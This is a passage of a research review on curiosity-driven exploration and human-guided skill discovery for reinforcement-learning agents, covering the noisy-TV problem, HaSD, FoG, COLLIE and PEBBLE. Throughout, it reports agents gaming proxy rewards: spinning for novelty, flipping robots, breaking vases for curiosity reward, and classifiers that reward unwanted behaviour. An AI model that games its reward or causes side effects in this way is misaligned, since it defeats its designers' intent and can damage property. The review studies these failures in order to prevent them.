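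### The noisy television

A noisy television strongly attracts an agent that seeks prediction error, because even a perfect model cannot predict the outcome of a truly random event. The model's average surprise equals the entropy of the event. If a television jumps to one of 32 equally likely channels at each press of a button, the average surprise is log₂ 32, or 5 bits, at the thousandth press as well as the first. No other part of the environment gives such reliable reward once the agent has learned to predict it.

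Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching the goal. It never did so with that reward alone, but when the researchers added a curiosity reward, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough.

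The researchers had not seen this problem in the games, which suggests that the games contain little of the relevant noise. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020), Matusch, Ba and Hafner later measured how predictable three Atari games and Minecraft are. In more than 80% of cases, a given image and action always led to the same next image. Streets and kitchens are much less predictable, so success in these games is weak evidence about whether a curious agent would get stuck there.

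Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe the problem as open. The difficulty lies in separating uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not, which existing methods do slowly or with strong assumptions about the environment. Their own method rewards improvement in place of error:

r = (expected error of the previous model) − (error of the current model)

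where "error" is the logarithm of the mean squared prediction error. A second network estimates the first term from recent experience. A random channel is as hard to predict after an update as before it, so the difference is about zero and the agent has no reason to keep watching. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and of Atari games, agents with this reward explored more of the maze and earned higher scores than agents with earlier methods. The proof that the reward tracks what the model learns assumes a simple bell-curve form of noise, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily analyse other cases.

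Even a complete solution would only stop the agent from wasting its time. A model can learn to predict how a vase breaks, so an agent rewarded for learning would still get some reward for breaking a few vases.

### Agents compared with human players

A game score reflects a single purpose, but people often do other things when they play. Matusch and colleagues therefore asked whether intrinsic rewards correspond more closely to human players' behavior than to the score. They tested this in Breakout, Seaquest, Montezuma's Revenge and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. In each Atari game they recorded seven agents: one that did nothing, one that acted at random, one trained on the score, and four curious agents (two kinds, each trained with the score and without it). They recorded five of these seven in Minecraft, for a total of 26 combinations of agent and environment and about 2.1 billion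 time steps.

The researchers then shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels with four levels of brightness so that images could be compared, and calculated three intrinsic objectives for each recording. Input entropy measures how widely and evenly an agent's images are spread. Information gain measures how much can be learned from the recording about which images follow which actions. Empowerment here measures how much information the agent's actions carried about the next image, which is the influence the agent used rather than the most it could have had. They also calculated human similarity, which is the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

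The correlations across the 26 combinations were as follows (1 means that two quantities rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relation):

| Objective | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Task reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All three intrinsic objectives track human similarity more closely than they track task reward. Matusch and colleagues recommend them over task reward for designing agents that behave like human players. The table supports this recommendation for two of the objectives but not for empowerment, which predicts human similarity no better than task reward does (0.66 against 0.67). In Seaquest, for example, the agent trained only on task reward saw about half as many of the human players' images, relative to the total, as the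 random agent did, presumably because it had settled into a narrow way of playing.

Some of the correlation comes from the agents that did nothing, which had low values on every measure. In Montezuma's Revenge, the correlation between input entropy and human similarity is about 0.83 across the published values for seven agents, but it drops to about 0.05 without the inactive agent. Among the remaining six agents, the correlation is higher in Breakout (about 0.8) and Seaquest (about 0.6), but these are small samples. Montezuma's Revenge is also the game that requires players to plan furthest ahead. The most humanlike agent there was a curious agent that also had access to the score, while one of the curious agents without the score resembled people slightly less than the random agent did.

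An agent that sees the same images as a person also behaves like one only in a weak sense, because the measure ignores the order of the images and the actions that led to them. Matusch and colleagues point out that the human dataset is small and that they do not know what instructions the players received. If the instructions were to aim for a high score, "human similarity" would partly measure the pursuit of that score.

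A further difficulty is that the researchers computed the objectives on behaviour they had already recorded. None of the agents was trained to maximise these exact quantities, though the curious ones pursued related rewards. In Minecraft, the random agent had the highest input entropy because turning the camera produces a stream of different images, so an agent trained hard to maximise it could do very well by spinning on the spot.

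Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study this gap between measuring a correlation and optimising it. They define a proxy as a stand-in reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions of an ordinary "base" policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as the self-driving cars behave much like human drivers. When the researchers trained those cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same happened in simulations of pandemic control and blood-sugar regulation, and in the training of a language model.

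They propose penalising the agent for straying from the states and actions of the base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that this method optimises one fixed proxy and gives no strong guarantee for other proxies that correlate just as well. A curious agent poses a more basic problem, because it is rewarded for leaving familiar states. The correlations in the table describe the region the recorded agents covered, and a more capable explorer would spend much of its time outside that region.

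### Whether people are driven by the same things

The other half of the argument is that people share these drives, and the evidence for this is fairly good. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move freely between environments that each contained a noisy but learnable sequence of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment when they were making more progress learning it, much as an agent with Hou and colleagues' reward would.

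*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of control. It analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, who start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements two at a time to make up to 720 things. The game offers no external reward. The researchers measured each element's empowerment by how many others it can help to create. "Human" leads to 83 and "alien" to only one. A model of the players' choices gave empowerment a weight of 0.38, against 0.22 for a preference for elements they had seldom used. Players were also more likely to keep playing after discovering an element that opened up many others.

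Brändle and colleagues then had 98 people play a version of the game with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, while 97 others played an ordinary version with the same rules for combining elements. The preference for empowering elements disappeared in the scrambled version. People had evidently been relying on what they already knew about clay, life and human beings. An agent that starts from random weights has no such knowledge, so a reward for empowerment would not necessarily lead it to play as people do.

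The researchers also discuss the worry that one person designed all the combinations in Little Alchemy 2. They answer that the players share the designer's intuitions and that games have to suit people's intuitions to be learnable. This is a reasonable defence for a study of human psychology. When the question is about agents, though, it supports the earlier objection, because it means the game already contains human ideas of what leads to what.

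*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents in the Minecraft-like game Crafter. The researchers let 24 adults and 26 children play for up to 20 minutes without a stated goal or a visible score. They trained agents for a million steps each, some on an entropy reward, some on a reward for gaining information, and some on an extrinsic reward for reaching milestones such as making a pickaxe. They then scored both groups on five measures of exploration, most of them based on those milestones.

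Adults took an average of only about 2,700 actions but still beat the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five. The information-seeking agents did about as well as the children except in how much of the map they covered, which supports the optimistic view more than the comparison with adults does. In adults, entropy, information gain and empowerment all correlated with progress. But the agents trained on entropy did worse than the other trained agents on all three, including entropy itself.

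Lidayan and colleagues suggest a reason for this result. They calculated entropy on a short description of the game: what the player was facing, what the player carried, and any gain in health or food. The agents' reward was based on their whole view of the surroundings, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as new. Such variety is easy to find but, as with the television, doesn't help the agent progress. So although entropy goes along with successful exploration in people, agents that pursued a version of it over a different state representation did not explore successfully. The adults also had years of experience with trees and tools, while the agents began with none. Nobody trained an agent on empowerment because calculating it required too much computation.

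Resembling people would have its own drawbacks. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people click through 61 linked images to find a goal five times. Fifty of the images formed a region where most clicks led to another image at random. Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but each person could in practice reach only one. Those who had found the 4-franc goal had nothing to gain by searching further, yet some still spent time in the random region. Those who had found the 2-franc goal kept returning to the random region through all the later rounds. Most participants could reconstruct much of the map afterwards, so not knowing the way back does not explain the behaviour. Of the algorithms tested, one that seeks novelty fitted their choices best.

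It seems that people can also get stuck in front of a noisy television if they hold the remote control, which Modirshanechi and colleagues compare to endless scrolling on social media. An agent with humanlike curiosity could therefore behave much as a person would and still leave the job undone. Someone who wants a household robot to clean the kitchen may be no happier to find it examining the contents of the drawers just because a person might do the same.

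### How much the environment decides

The clearest evidence of the environment's effect comes from cases where the environment changed but the reward formula stayed the same. In Burda and colleagues' maze, the curiosity reward reliably helped the agent until a television was added, which seriously distracted it. In their Atari experiments, the same reward produced good play in Breakout and worse than random play in Atlantis. The control reward encouraged skilled play in many games, but suicide in those with a flashing final screen. The environment evidently determines whether seeking novelty or control leads to anything people value. The reward formula and the state representation still matter, as Demon Attack and Crafter show, because they affect whether an agent finds a path that the environment offers.

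The favourable results come almost entirely from games. When a player fails, the game usually goes back to a beginning that the agent knows well, so failure earns little curiosity reward. A kitchen doesn't reset when a robot drops a glass. The floor is covered with pieces the robot has never seen before, so a curiosity reward would encourage it to drop glasses. People design kitchens too, but for users who already know not to break things.

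Developers could use this difference. If a simulated kitchen returned to its familiar starting state whenever something broke, a curious agent would probably learn to handle glasses carefully, for the same reason that Burda and colleagues' agent kept the ball in play. The agent might keep the habit in a real kitchen if its training had stopped by then, but further curiosity training there would remove the reason for it. The developers would also have to decide beforehand which events should trigger a restart, and in doing so they would be specifying what people want.

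## The case for building human intent into pretraining

Developers who make a simulated kitchen restart whenever a glass breaks already give the agent some information about what people want. Some researchers argue for providing such information deliberately, with a human signal that steers exploration. The agent would then spend its pretraining on behaviour people might use and avoid behaviour they object to.

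One reason is that the real world offers too much to explore. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* that most curiosity-driven robots have trained in simple laboratories, where there is so little to learn that a robot will probably pick up whatever its user later asks for. A house offers practically endless surprising effects, so a robot that follows its curiosity there may never practise anything useful. It may also search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room.

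People also care how a robot gets a result. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. Anyone who checked only the final state would be satisfied. An earlier method from the same group, CDP, used human preferences to choose the regions where skills should end. In tests, some of its skills reached desirable places but took routes that people wouldn't want.

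### Where the signal comes from

The most direct approach is for the user to define safety constraints before training starts, as in the safety-aware skill discovery that Sunin Kim and colleagues presented in 2023. A "safety critic", a network that estimates the risk of breaking a constraint, then restrains the search for skills. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, describe the technique as Lagrangian, meaning that the penalty for unsafe behaviour grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks when it complies. The user can therefore set a limit without working out how large the penalty must be. But users can only rule out dangers they know about, as *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* points out. It proposes that a person watch the training and react to whatever the agent discovers.

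Other methods use examples or judgements. DoDont, by Hyunseung Kim and colleagues (2024), trains a classifier on videos of what the agent should and should not do. In HaSD, from *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, people choose which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. FoG, by Yang and colleagues, uses a foundation model to evaluate the agent's situation against a written description. In COLLIE, people mark short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad.

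DoDont, FoG, COLLIE and HaSD all build on LSD or METRA, which reward the agent for covering distance. The first three use the human signal to change how distance is measured. A step counts as longer in desirable states and shorter in undesirable ones, so the agent gets more reward for moving around where people approve. HaSD leaves the distance measure unchanged and adds a second reward.

### Adding a preference reward

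HaSD starts with a phase of unguided skill discovery, because a beginner's behaviour is too limited to compare usefully. After that, a person regularly sees pairs of short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. A network learns to give every state and action a number, on the assumption that

P(person prefers stretch 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the totals of those numbers over the two stretches. If the totals are 2 and 1, for instance, the person should pick the first stretch about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities fit the choices the person made. The agent's reward is then

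r = αr_Ha + r_DSD

where r_Ha is the network's output, r_DSD is LSD's reward for covering distance, and α sets how much the preferences count.

Suppose a step through a hazardous area earns 1.0 for distance and −0.5 for preference, while a safe step earns 0.8 and 0. With the preference reward weighted by α, the totals are 1.0 − 0.5α and 0.8, so the agent does better on the safe route once α exceeds 0.4. At α = 0.2, the hazardous step still scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8. The HaSD experiments used 0.2, but the effect of that weight depends on the sizes of the two rewards. Because the rewards are added, a large enough distance reward can always outweigh the preference penalty. If the hazardous step earned 1.5 for distance, the agent would take it unless α exceeded 1.4.

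The main test took place in a circular room with four fixed hazardous areas, where the agent could see only its own coordinates. After pretraining, the researchers trained a controller that picked one skill at each step and had to reach randomly placed goals. It received a reward only on arrival, and nobody told it about the hazards. They then measured how often it reached 1,000 sample goals and how much cost it ran up in hazardous areas on the way:

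| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.01 |
| SMERL with learned preferences | 68.9% | 3.86 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.49 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

LSD and DIAYN had no human signal. SMERL puts a high reward first and variety second.

Compared with LSD's skills, HaSD's reduced the cost by 44% and lowered the success rate by one percentage point. This is good evidence for guiding pretraining, because the controller's own reward gave it no incentive to avoid the hazards, so the avoidance must have come from the skills. The protection was only partial, since more than half of the cost remained.

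In this test, the person was replaced by a formula that added the agent's distance from its starting point to the length of its last step, and subtracted 1 if the agent was in a hazardous area. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a known preference from comparisons, but not that it can recover the less tidy preferences of real people. In a smaller test with human judgements, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour by looking at pictures of the agent's path. They trained a reward network on these answers and used it in place of the person during pretraining. The results were similar but somewhat noisier. This too is a favourable case, because the people making the comparisons had designed the task and knew exactly what to look for.

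HaSD also depends on how well its underlying skill-discovery method works. The researchers tested it on five simulated robots in a larger room with hazards. With the two-dimensional "point" robot and the racing car, HaSD again combined wide coverage with low cost. With an ordinary car, a robot dog and the four-legged ant, LSD failed to learn skills that covered much ground, so HaSD had to rely mostly on the preference reward.

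### Multiplying by a score

FoG uses multiplication where HaSD uses addition:

r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

The second factor is METRA's reward for covering distance. f(s′) is a score between 0 and 1 for the state the agent has just reached. In practice, the score is 1 for a desirable state and a fixed lower value, usually 0, for any other state.

With the same two steps as before, the hazardous one now earns 1.0 × 0 = 0 and the safe one earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The hazardous step earns nothing no matter how much distance it covers. If the lower value is 0.5, the hazardous step earns 0.5, and if it is 0.8, the hazardous step earns as much as the safe one. Yang and colleagues tested these three values with a simulated cheetah that was supposed to stay on its feet, and it flipped more often as the value rose.

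But a score of 0 is not a penalty. An agent crossing a hazard loses only the reward it could have earned elsewhere, and crossing may still raise its total reward if there is enough room on the far side. Suppose an agent has 60 steps left. If it stays on the near side, it can make 40 more useful steps at 0.8 each, for a total of 32. If it spends 10 steps crossing the hazard at 0 each and then makes 50 useful steps at 0.8 each, it earns 40. HaSD's preference reward can be negative, so the crossing itself can lower the agent's total.

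The score comes from a foundation model. For agents that learn from body readings, Yang and colleagues described the robot to ChatGPT or Claude and asked for a short program to compute it. The program for the cheetah checked whether the angle of its front tip exceeded 90 degrees. For agents that learn from camera images, they used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They had CLIP compare each image with two sentences, one about a robot standing normally and one about a robot flipping over, and the score was 1 if the image was closer to the first.

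In the image-based test, METRA's cheetah flipped in over 70% of episodes and DoDont's in more than 35%. FoG's cheetah flipped least and covered about as much ground as either. FoG also handled descriptions that would be hard to turn into a formula. Ten people compared videos of FoG's and METRA's skills. When the researchers had asked for a "twisted" humanoid, the viewers picked FoG's as the more twisted 90% of the time. When the humanoid hung from a string like a puppet, they judged FoG's movements more like running 70% of the time.

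The foundation model helps less where people can easily write the score themselves. A hand-written score that gave 1 for permitted floor and 0 for the rest kept the agents away from forbidden areas better than FoG did. The model's scores also worked poorly as the only reward. The agents settled into static poses, which Yang and colleagues attribute to noise in the scores. In FoG, the distance reward gets the agent moving, and the score only has to determine which movements should count.

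### How many labels it takes

Human judgements take time to collect, and HaSD needs many of them. With only 40 comparisons, its skills were about as well aligned as LSD's, so the guidance had no visible benefit. Luan and colleagues designed COLLIE for cases where few judgements are available. In most of their tests it uses 40 labelled stretches of 20 steps each, and it does not train a separate network to predict people's judgements.

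It relies instead on METRA's state representation, in which states a few steps apart lie close together. For any state s, the algorithm finds the distance to the nearest state labelled bad (d₀), neutral (d₁) and good (d₂), and computes

w(s) = (e^(−d₁) + 2e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

This weight lies between 0 and 2 and multiplies the distance reward. A state at distances 3, 2 and 0.5 from its nearest bad, neutral and good examples gets a weight of about 1.7. Swapping the bad and good distances lowers the weight to about 0.3. COLLIE chooses which stretches to show people by finding states far from any labelled state. Luan and colleagues prove that with unlimited labels, classifying states by their nearest labelled neighbour would produce at most about twice the lowest possible error rate, but the proof is of little use for estimating the error rate with 40 labels.

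The method assumes that states close together in time are about equally desirable. This is reasonable for the kinds of hazard the researchers tested, a forbidden part of the floor and a robot lying on its back. The assumption fails for sudden damage. METRA's representation keeps an intact vase and a broken one close together, so labeling the intact vase "good" also raises the weight of the broken one.

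Luan and colleagues gave each set of skills one point for every safe square of floor it visited and subtracted one for every unsafe square. When an ant was allowed only in a wedge to the north, COLLIE scored 1,333 and unguided METRA scored −1,426, while a perfect, hand-written signal gave a score of 1,381. When the permitted area was a circle, COLLIE scored 362, METRA scored −1,247, and the hand-written signal gave 621. COLLIE's score in the circle test was almost the same (361) when human labellers provided 40 labels per run.

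The results were weaker on a floor with four large holes to avoid. METRA scored 1,179 without any guidance, and COLLIE scored 1,149. Of the squares COLLIE covered, 91% were safe, compared with 75% for METRA, but METRA covered so much more floor that it scored slightly higher. COLLIE scored 830 with 20 labels and 766 with 10, both well below METRA's score with none, although Luan and colleagues conclude that COLLIE works even with that few. In the northern wedge, COLLIE with 10 labels still did far better than METRA, but its results varied widely between runs.

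Another of their tests supports the view that a low weight is not a punishment. They ran randomly chosen skills from the circle task and subtracted 20 points for every step outside the circle. COLLIE's skills averaged −913 points. Even those trained with the perfect signal averaged −596, so they must have spent dozens of steps outside. Once an agent has left the circle, moving outward earns it little, but turning back reduces its reward because it has to move against its assigned direction.

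The researchers also tried adding w(s) to the distance reward instead of multiplying by it, and the score on the floor with holes fell from 1,149 to 354. This counts against that particular sum but not necessarily against the one HaSD uses. The weight w(s) is never negative, so an agent can collect it by standing still in a neutral spot, whereas HaSD's reward can be negative and has an adjustable α.

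The type of question matters as well as the number. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, who also developed HaSD, argue in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) that comparisons become inefficient when people want several kinds of skill. In their method, SRSD, a person looks at one stretch of behaviour and either names its category, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the other half divides evenly among four useful categories. A category label tells the agent about a useful skill half the time. A comparison aimed at one chosen category does so only if the first stretch belongs to that category and the second does not, which happens 11% of the time. With 16 useful categories, the figure for comparisons drops to 3%, while the figure for labels is still 50%.

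An experiment supports this. In a round room where the useful skills were trips to particular sectors, HaSD began to miss sectors once there were four, while SRSD covered as many as 16 fairly evenly. On simulated walking and hopping bodies, SRSD also did better than unguided methods after fine-tuning, but its pretraining had information about the test that theirs lacked. The categories were the tasks on which the researchers later tested the agents, and the simulated labels came from the rewards for those tasks. HaSD had similar information, and SRSD's lead over it was clear only after fine-tuning.

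A person can mark a broken vase as bad only after the agent has broken one, even if the method needs few labels. In the round room with hazards, HaSD's agent explored for 30,000 of its million steps, or 400 episodes, before anyone gave feedback. Ten feedback sessions followed, 12,000 steps apart. The last came about 15% of the way through training, and the agent received no feedback on anything it discovered later. COLLIE introduces its guidance gradually because abrupt changes disturb early learning. The results for HaSD, FoG and COLLIE describe finished skills and do not count the harm done during training. Written constraints and FoG's descriptions can take effect from the first step, but they require somebody to foresee the danger.

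### When the judge is wrong

The model that scores a guided agent's behaviour can reward things people don't want, and the agent then learns to do them. Yang and colleagues found this problem when they ran DoDont on the cheetah. They trained the classifier on eight videos, four of normal running and four of flipping, until it was more than 97% accurate on them. During pretraining it still gave high scores to new flips, because it had learned to tell the videos apart by the colour of the ground and made little use of the robot's posture.

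METRA needed the ground colour to locate the agent. According to Yang and colleagues, DoDont's developers avoided the problem by showing the classifier a plain floor and giving the agent its exact body readings. Yang and colleagues wanted every method to learn from images alone, so their test shows a weakness of DoDont in a harder setting and does not contradict its original results. DoDont succeeded in keeping a four-legged robot out of one corner of the floor, a task where ground colour was the right cue.

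This failure resembles goal misgeneralization, except that it occurs in the classifier that judges the agent. Two features went together in the training examples, and the classifier relied on the wrong one, which its high accuracy on those examples did not reveal. CLIP avoided this particular error because it had learned from a far larger collection of pictures and words, but it makes other errors. When Yang and colleagues used CLIP to label the frames of DoDont's training videos, the resulting classifier was only about 70% accurate.

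They also tested how much error FoG tolerates by randomly reversing the score during training. The more often they reversed it, the more the cheetah flipped. But it covered about the same amount of ground even when half of the scores were reversed, which left no information in the signal. With an unreliable judge, an agent may therefore look active and varied but have lost its guidance, and measuring variety would hardly reveal the problem.

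Most of the results for HaSD, COLLIE and SRSD depend on simulated judges, which is a further reason for doubt. Hussonnois and colleagues compared their simulated labels with 400 labels they had assigned by hand in about 20 minutes, and the two sets disagreed 30% of the time. Often the agent had stopped just outside a target area, which the researchers accepted but the simulation rejected. The skills learned from the two sets of labels looked alike, so the method seems to work despite mild disagreement, but it might not if the disagreement were about something that matters more to people than the edge of a target.

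### What guidance costs in variety

Guidance removes behaviour from the repertoire, and some of what it removes may be useful. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* shows this with a version of HaSD in which α is an input to the policy, so that a user can choose the balance after training. At α = 0 the skills cover the whole room, hazards included. As α rises they avoid the hazards more strictly and also cover less of the safe floor. The agent handled values in between those it had trained on, but not values outside that range. (The researchers warn that a negative α would produce skills that people dislike, so anyone who can change this one number can turn the guidance around.)

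The trade-off between exploration and avoiding unwanted behavior is not fixed. When Yang and colleagues tried to stop a four-legged robot from flipping, a score of 0 for flipped states kept flips below 20%, but the robot almost always stayed near its starting point. With a score of 0.1, it covered much more ground and stopped flipping altogether. The strictest setting led to both less exploration and more flipping, presumably because a robot that earns nothing whenever it tips over early in training has little chance to learn to walk.

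Avoiding a hazard can also keep an agent from exploring safe areas nearby. On the floor with holes, COLLIE's ant never explored the areas directly behind them, even with the perfect signal. Luan and colleagues trace this to METRA, which rewards progress in one direction. An agent that has gone around a hole gets the most reward by continuing straight ahead, so it has no reason to turn in behind the hole. Giving the agent a larger space of skills did not fix the problem. A household robot might similarly steer clear of a glass table and never learn to clean the corner behind it.

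On the other hand, much of the variety in unguided skills is useless, and guidance can replace it with variety that people want. In one of the HaSD experiments, simulated preferences favoured moving a box. With every robot tested, HaSD's skills pushed the box to more parts of the room than LSD's did. LSD's agents could push the box too, but they could also earn their reward just by moving themselves. So whether guidance narrows a repertoire depends on whether one counts all the states the agent reaches or only those that matter to the user.

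Which behaviors are wanted also depends on the user. Yang and colleagues set out to eliminate flips, but flips are among the relevant skills that SRSD's agents were meant to learn.

### Several wishes at once

Most of these experiments test one human preference at a time, and agents can fail to satisfy even two. Yang and colleagues wanted a simulated cheetah to stay upright and keep to the left, so they gave a state a score of 1 only if it met both conditions. The cheetah learned not to flip but did not keep to the left. They found that combining conditions restricts exploration so much that an agent may satisfy one and ignore the rest, or stop moving.

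The purpose framework of Baldassarre and colleagues is a plan for robots that must serve many wishes in places nobody described to them beforehand. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers, and a desire is the robot's internal version of it. Desires include needs, which the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, and missions, which the robot learns from its user. Desires are general, so the robot has to turn them into specific goals in each place. In one kitchen the goal might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

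This structure separates problems that a single reward combines. The robot's desire may not match the person's purpose, which Baldassarre and colleagues call the alignment problem. Even if the two match, the robot may not recognise which arrangement of objects would satisfy the desire (the grounding problem). And when desires compete, it has to decide which comes first (arbitration). The robot can follow a strict order, in which it must fully satisfy the desire not to hurt people or damage things before it attends to cleaning. Or it can weigh all the desires together, which allows compromise but also lets a strong enough desire to clean outweigh the desire not to break something, much as distance can outweigh preference in HaSD.

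A purpose can also cover a class of goals. A user might want a robot to learn everything it can about handling fruit and vegetables, so that the user can decide later what to ask for. Baldassarre and colleagues measure success in that case by the robot's average competence across all the goals in the class. Pretraining still prepares the robot for unknown tasks, which was its original aim, but only for tasks the user might set.

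The framework does not make wishes easy to express. Suppose a user gives a robot a utility of 1 for visiting someone during the day. The robot also visits at night, since nothing discourages it. The user then adds a penalty of 10 for night visits and a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night, so a robot that does both in one night scores −9. The user discovers each wish they left out by watching the robot do something unwelcome, which is tolerable when the robot visits late but less so when it breaks a vase.

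The 2024 paper is theoretical. Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, later tested the approach in simulation and on a physical robot. They used language models to translate what a user says into the robot's motivation. The first model asks questions until the user confirms that it has understood, the second breaks the purpose into weighted missions, and the third writes a "drive" for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows with the distance from completion. For a mission to put a red apple on the right side of a table, the drive was

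max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

where x_red is the apple's position from left to right. At 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and anywhere beyond 0.5 it is zero.

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table", with 15 for each of three tasks. They compared the first model's interpretation of each request with a full description they had written. Dialogue with the user made the most difference. A picture of the intended result helped when there was no dialogue, but not enough to settle the meaning reliably. With dialogue, the picture mainly saved time, reducing the average number of rounds of questions from 4.5 to 3.

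Harder tasks caused more trouble. When the request was to stack cylinders by size, 6 of the 15 sets of drives were invalid even after dialogue, mostly because the questions had not removed all the ambiguity. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues noticed that the system produced practically the same drives on every run when the purpose was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. They suggest that the robot ask again when the drives differ. This would be a useful safeguard because the robot could detect the problem before it moved, though it would miss a misunderstanding that the system repeated on every run.

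In the final test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials, it consistently reached the goal in three or four iterations, which is close to the practical minimum. Exploring for novelty alone would normally take longer. This shows that a request in ordinary language can steer a curious robot to a particular result. However, a robot with a formula for the goal has an obvious advantage over one without, and the experiment did not measure whether the robot avoided anything.

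The apple formula depends only on the apple's position, so the drive is equally low whether the robot throws the apple to the right or sets it down there gently. Another mission in the same set requires the robot to hold the apple first, but none covers bruising it or knocking over a glass on the way. The robot's motivation therefore includes only the part of human intent that came up in the conversation.

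## The case that later training can correct what pretraining got wrong

Pretraining may not need to account for human wishes if people can correct the agent afterwards. On this view, pretraining only has to give the agent a range of behaviours, some of which may be bad. People can then use a task reward, a controller or feedback to select the ones they want. For example, a simulated cheetah that has learned both to run and to roll is not a problem if its user can get it to run.

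### Teaching by comparison

The best support for this view comes from Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, a method for training agents from human preferences. Like HaSD, it begins without human guidance, because an untrained agent gives people little to compare. During this reward-free pretraining, the agent earns a version of Liu and Abbeel's nearest-neighbour reward:

r = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

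Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest of the agent's stored states. After 10,000 steps, the agent's behaviour is varied enough for comparisons to be informative.

The algorithm then alternates between learning a reward and training the agent on it. For each pair of one-second clips, the teacher picks the better one, and a network learns a reward that fits these choices, much as in HaSD. Whenever the reward network changes, the algorithm rescores all the stored experience, including experience from pretraining, so a somersault that earned a high novelty score can become an example of what to avoid.

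In the main tests, a program that knew the true task reward replaced the teacher. With 1,400 comparisons, agents matched those trained directly on the task reward at running as a cheetah and at walking on two and four legs. An earlier preference method did not match its own reward-trained counterpart even with 2,100 comparisons. Without pretraining, PEBBLE's four-legged robot learned more slowly and ended up walking worse. Adding pretraining to the earlier method also improved its results on both walking tasks.

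Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours themselves, spending at most an hour on each. They taught a one-legged hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Under the benchmark's hand-written reward, a two-legged walker had earned top scores while walking on only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the walker learned to use both.

These results show that pretraining can make a given amount of human feedback more effective. They are weaker evidence on whether feedback removes bad habits, because 10,000 steps of pretraining leave little time for any to form. URLB's longest pretraining run is 200 times as long. Lee and colleagues did not repeat the two-legged walking experiment without pretraining, so that experiment is evidence for human feedback but not for combining it with pretraining.

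### Choosing from a fixed repertoire

Another approach leaves the pretrained network as it is and uses the task reward only to choose a skill. Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, tested four agents of this kind on a total of 64 tasks. Three of the four had learned from recordings of a novelty-seeking explorer. Each skill code z stands for a simple reward, φ(s)ᵀz, and the agent learns a policy that does well on it. When a user supplies a task reward r, the program looks for the code whose simple reward fits it best:

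z_r = argmin over z of E[(r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)²]

In *APS*, Liu and Abbeel (2021) identified tasks in the same way and then fine-tuned for 100,000 steps. Across 57 Atari games, their agents' median score was about three times that of a standard agent trained on the task for 10 million steps.

The fit can fail because it can only use distinctions in the state representation φ, which the agent learned before it was given the task. Suppose a task gives 1 for being in the kitchen with the vase intact and −1 for being there with the vase broken, but φ records only which room the agent is in. If the vase is broken in 10% of the recorded kitchen states, the best fit gives every kitchen state 0.8. The agent goes to the kitchen as asked, but the fitted reward gives it no reason to keep the vase intact.

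Sikchi and colleagues corrected such errors by letting the agent try other codes in the environment and measuring the true reward. This improved performance by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so the repertoires contained better behaviour than the initial fit had found. Retraining the whole policy network made performance drop much more at first than searching over codes did, and on a simulated humanoid it took only a few steps to erase what the agent had learned. The only search method that avoided any initial loss requires returning the agent to chosen earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real robot.

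Searching among codes finds good behaviour only if the repertoire contains some. HaSD's controller, for instance, had no reward for avoiding hazards and avoided them only to the extent that its skills did. The search also leaves the bad skills in place, so another user can still select them, deliberately or by accident. A skill may also not work outside the conditions in which the agent learned it. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) traces some failures on later tasks to policies that depended on information about the wider surroundings.

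### What the later reward leaves out

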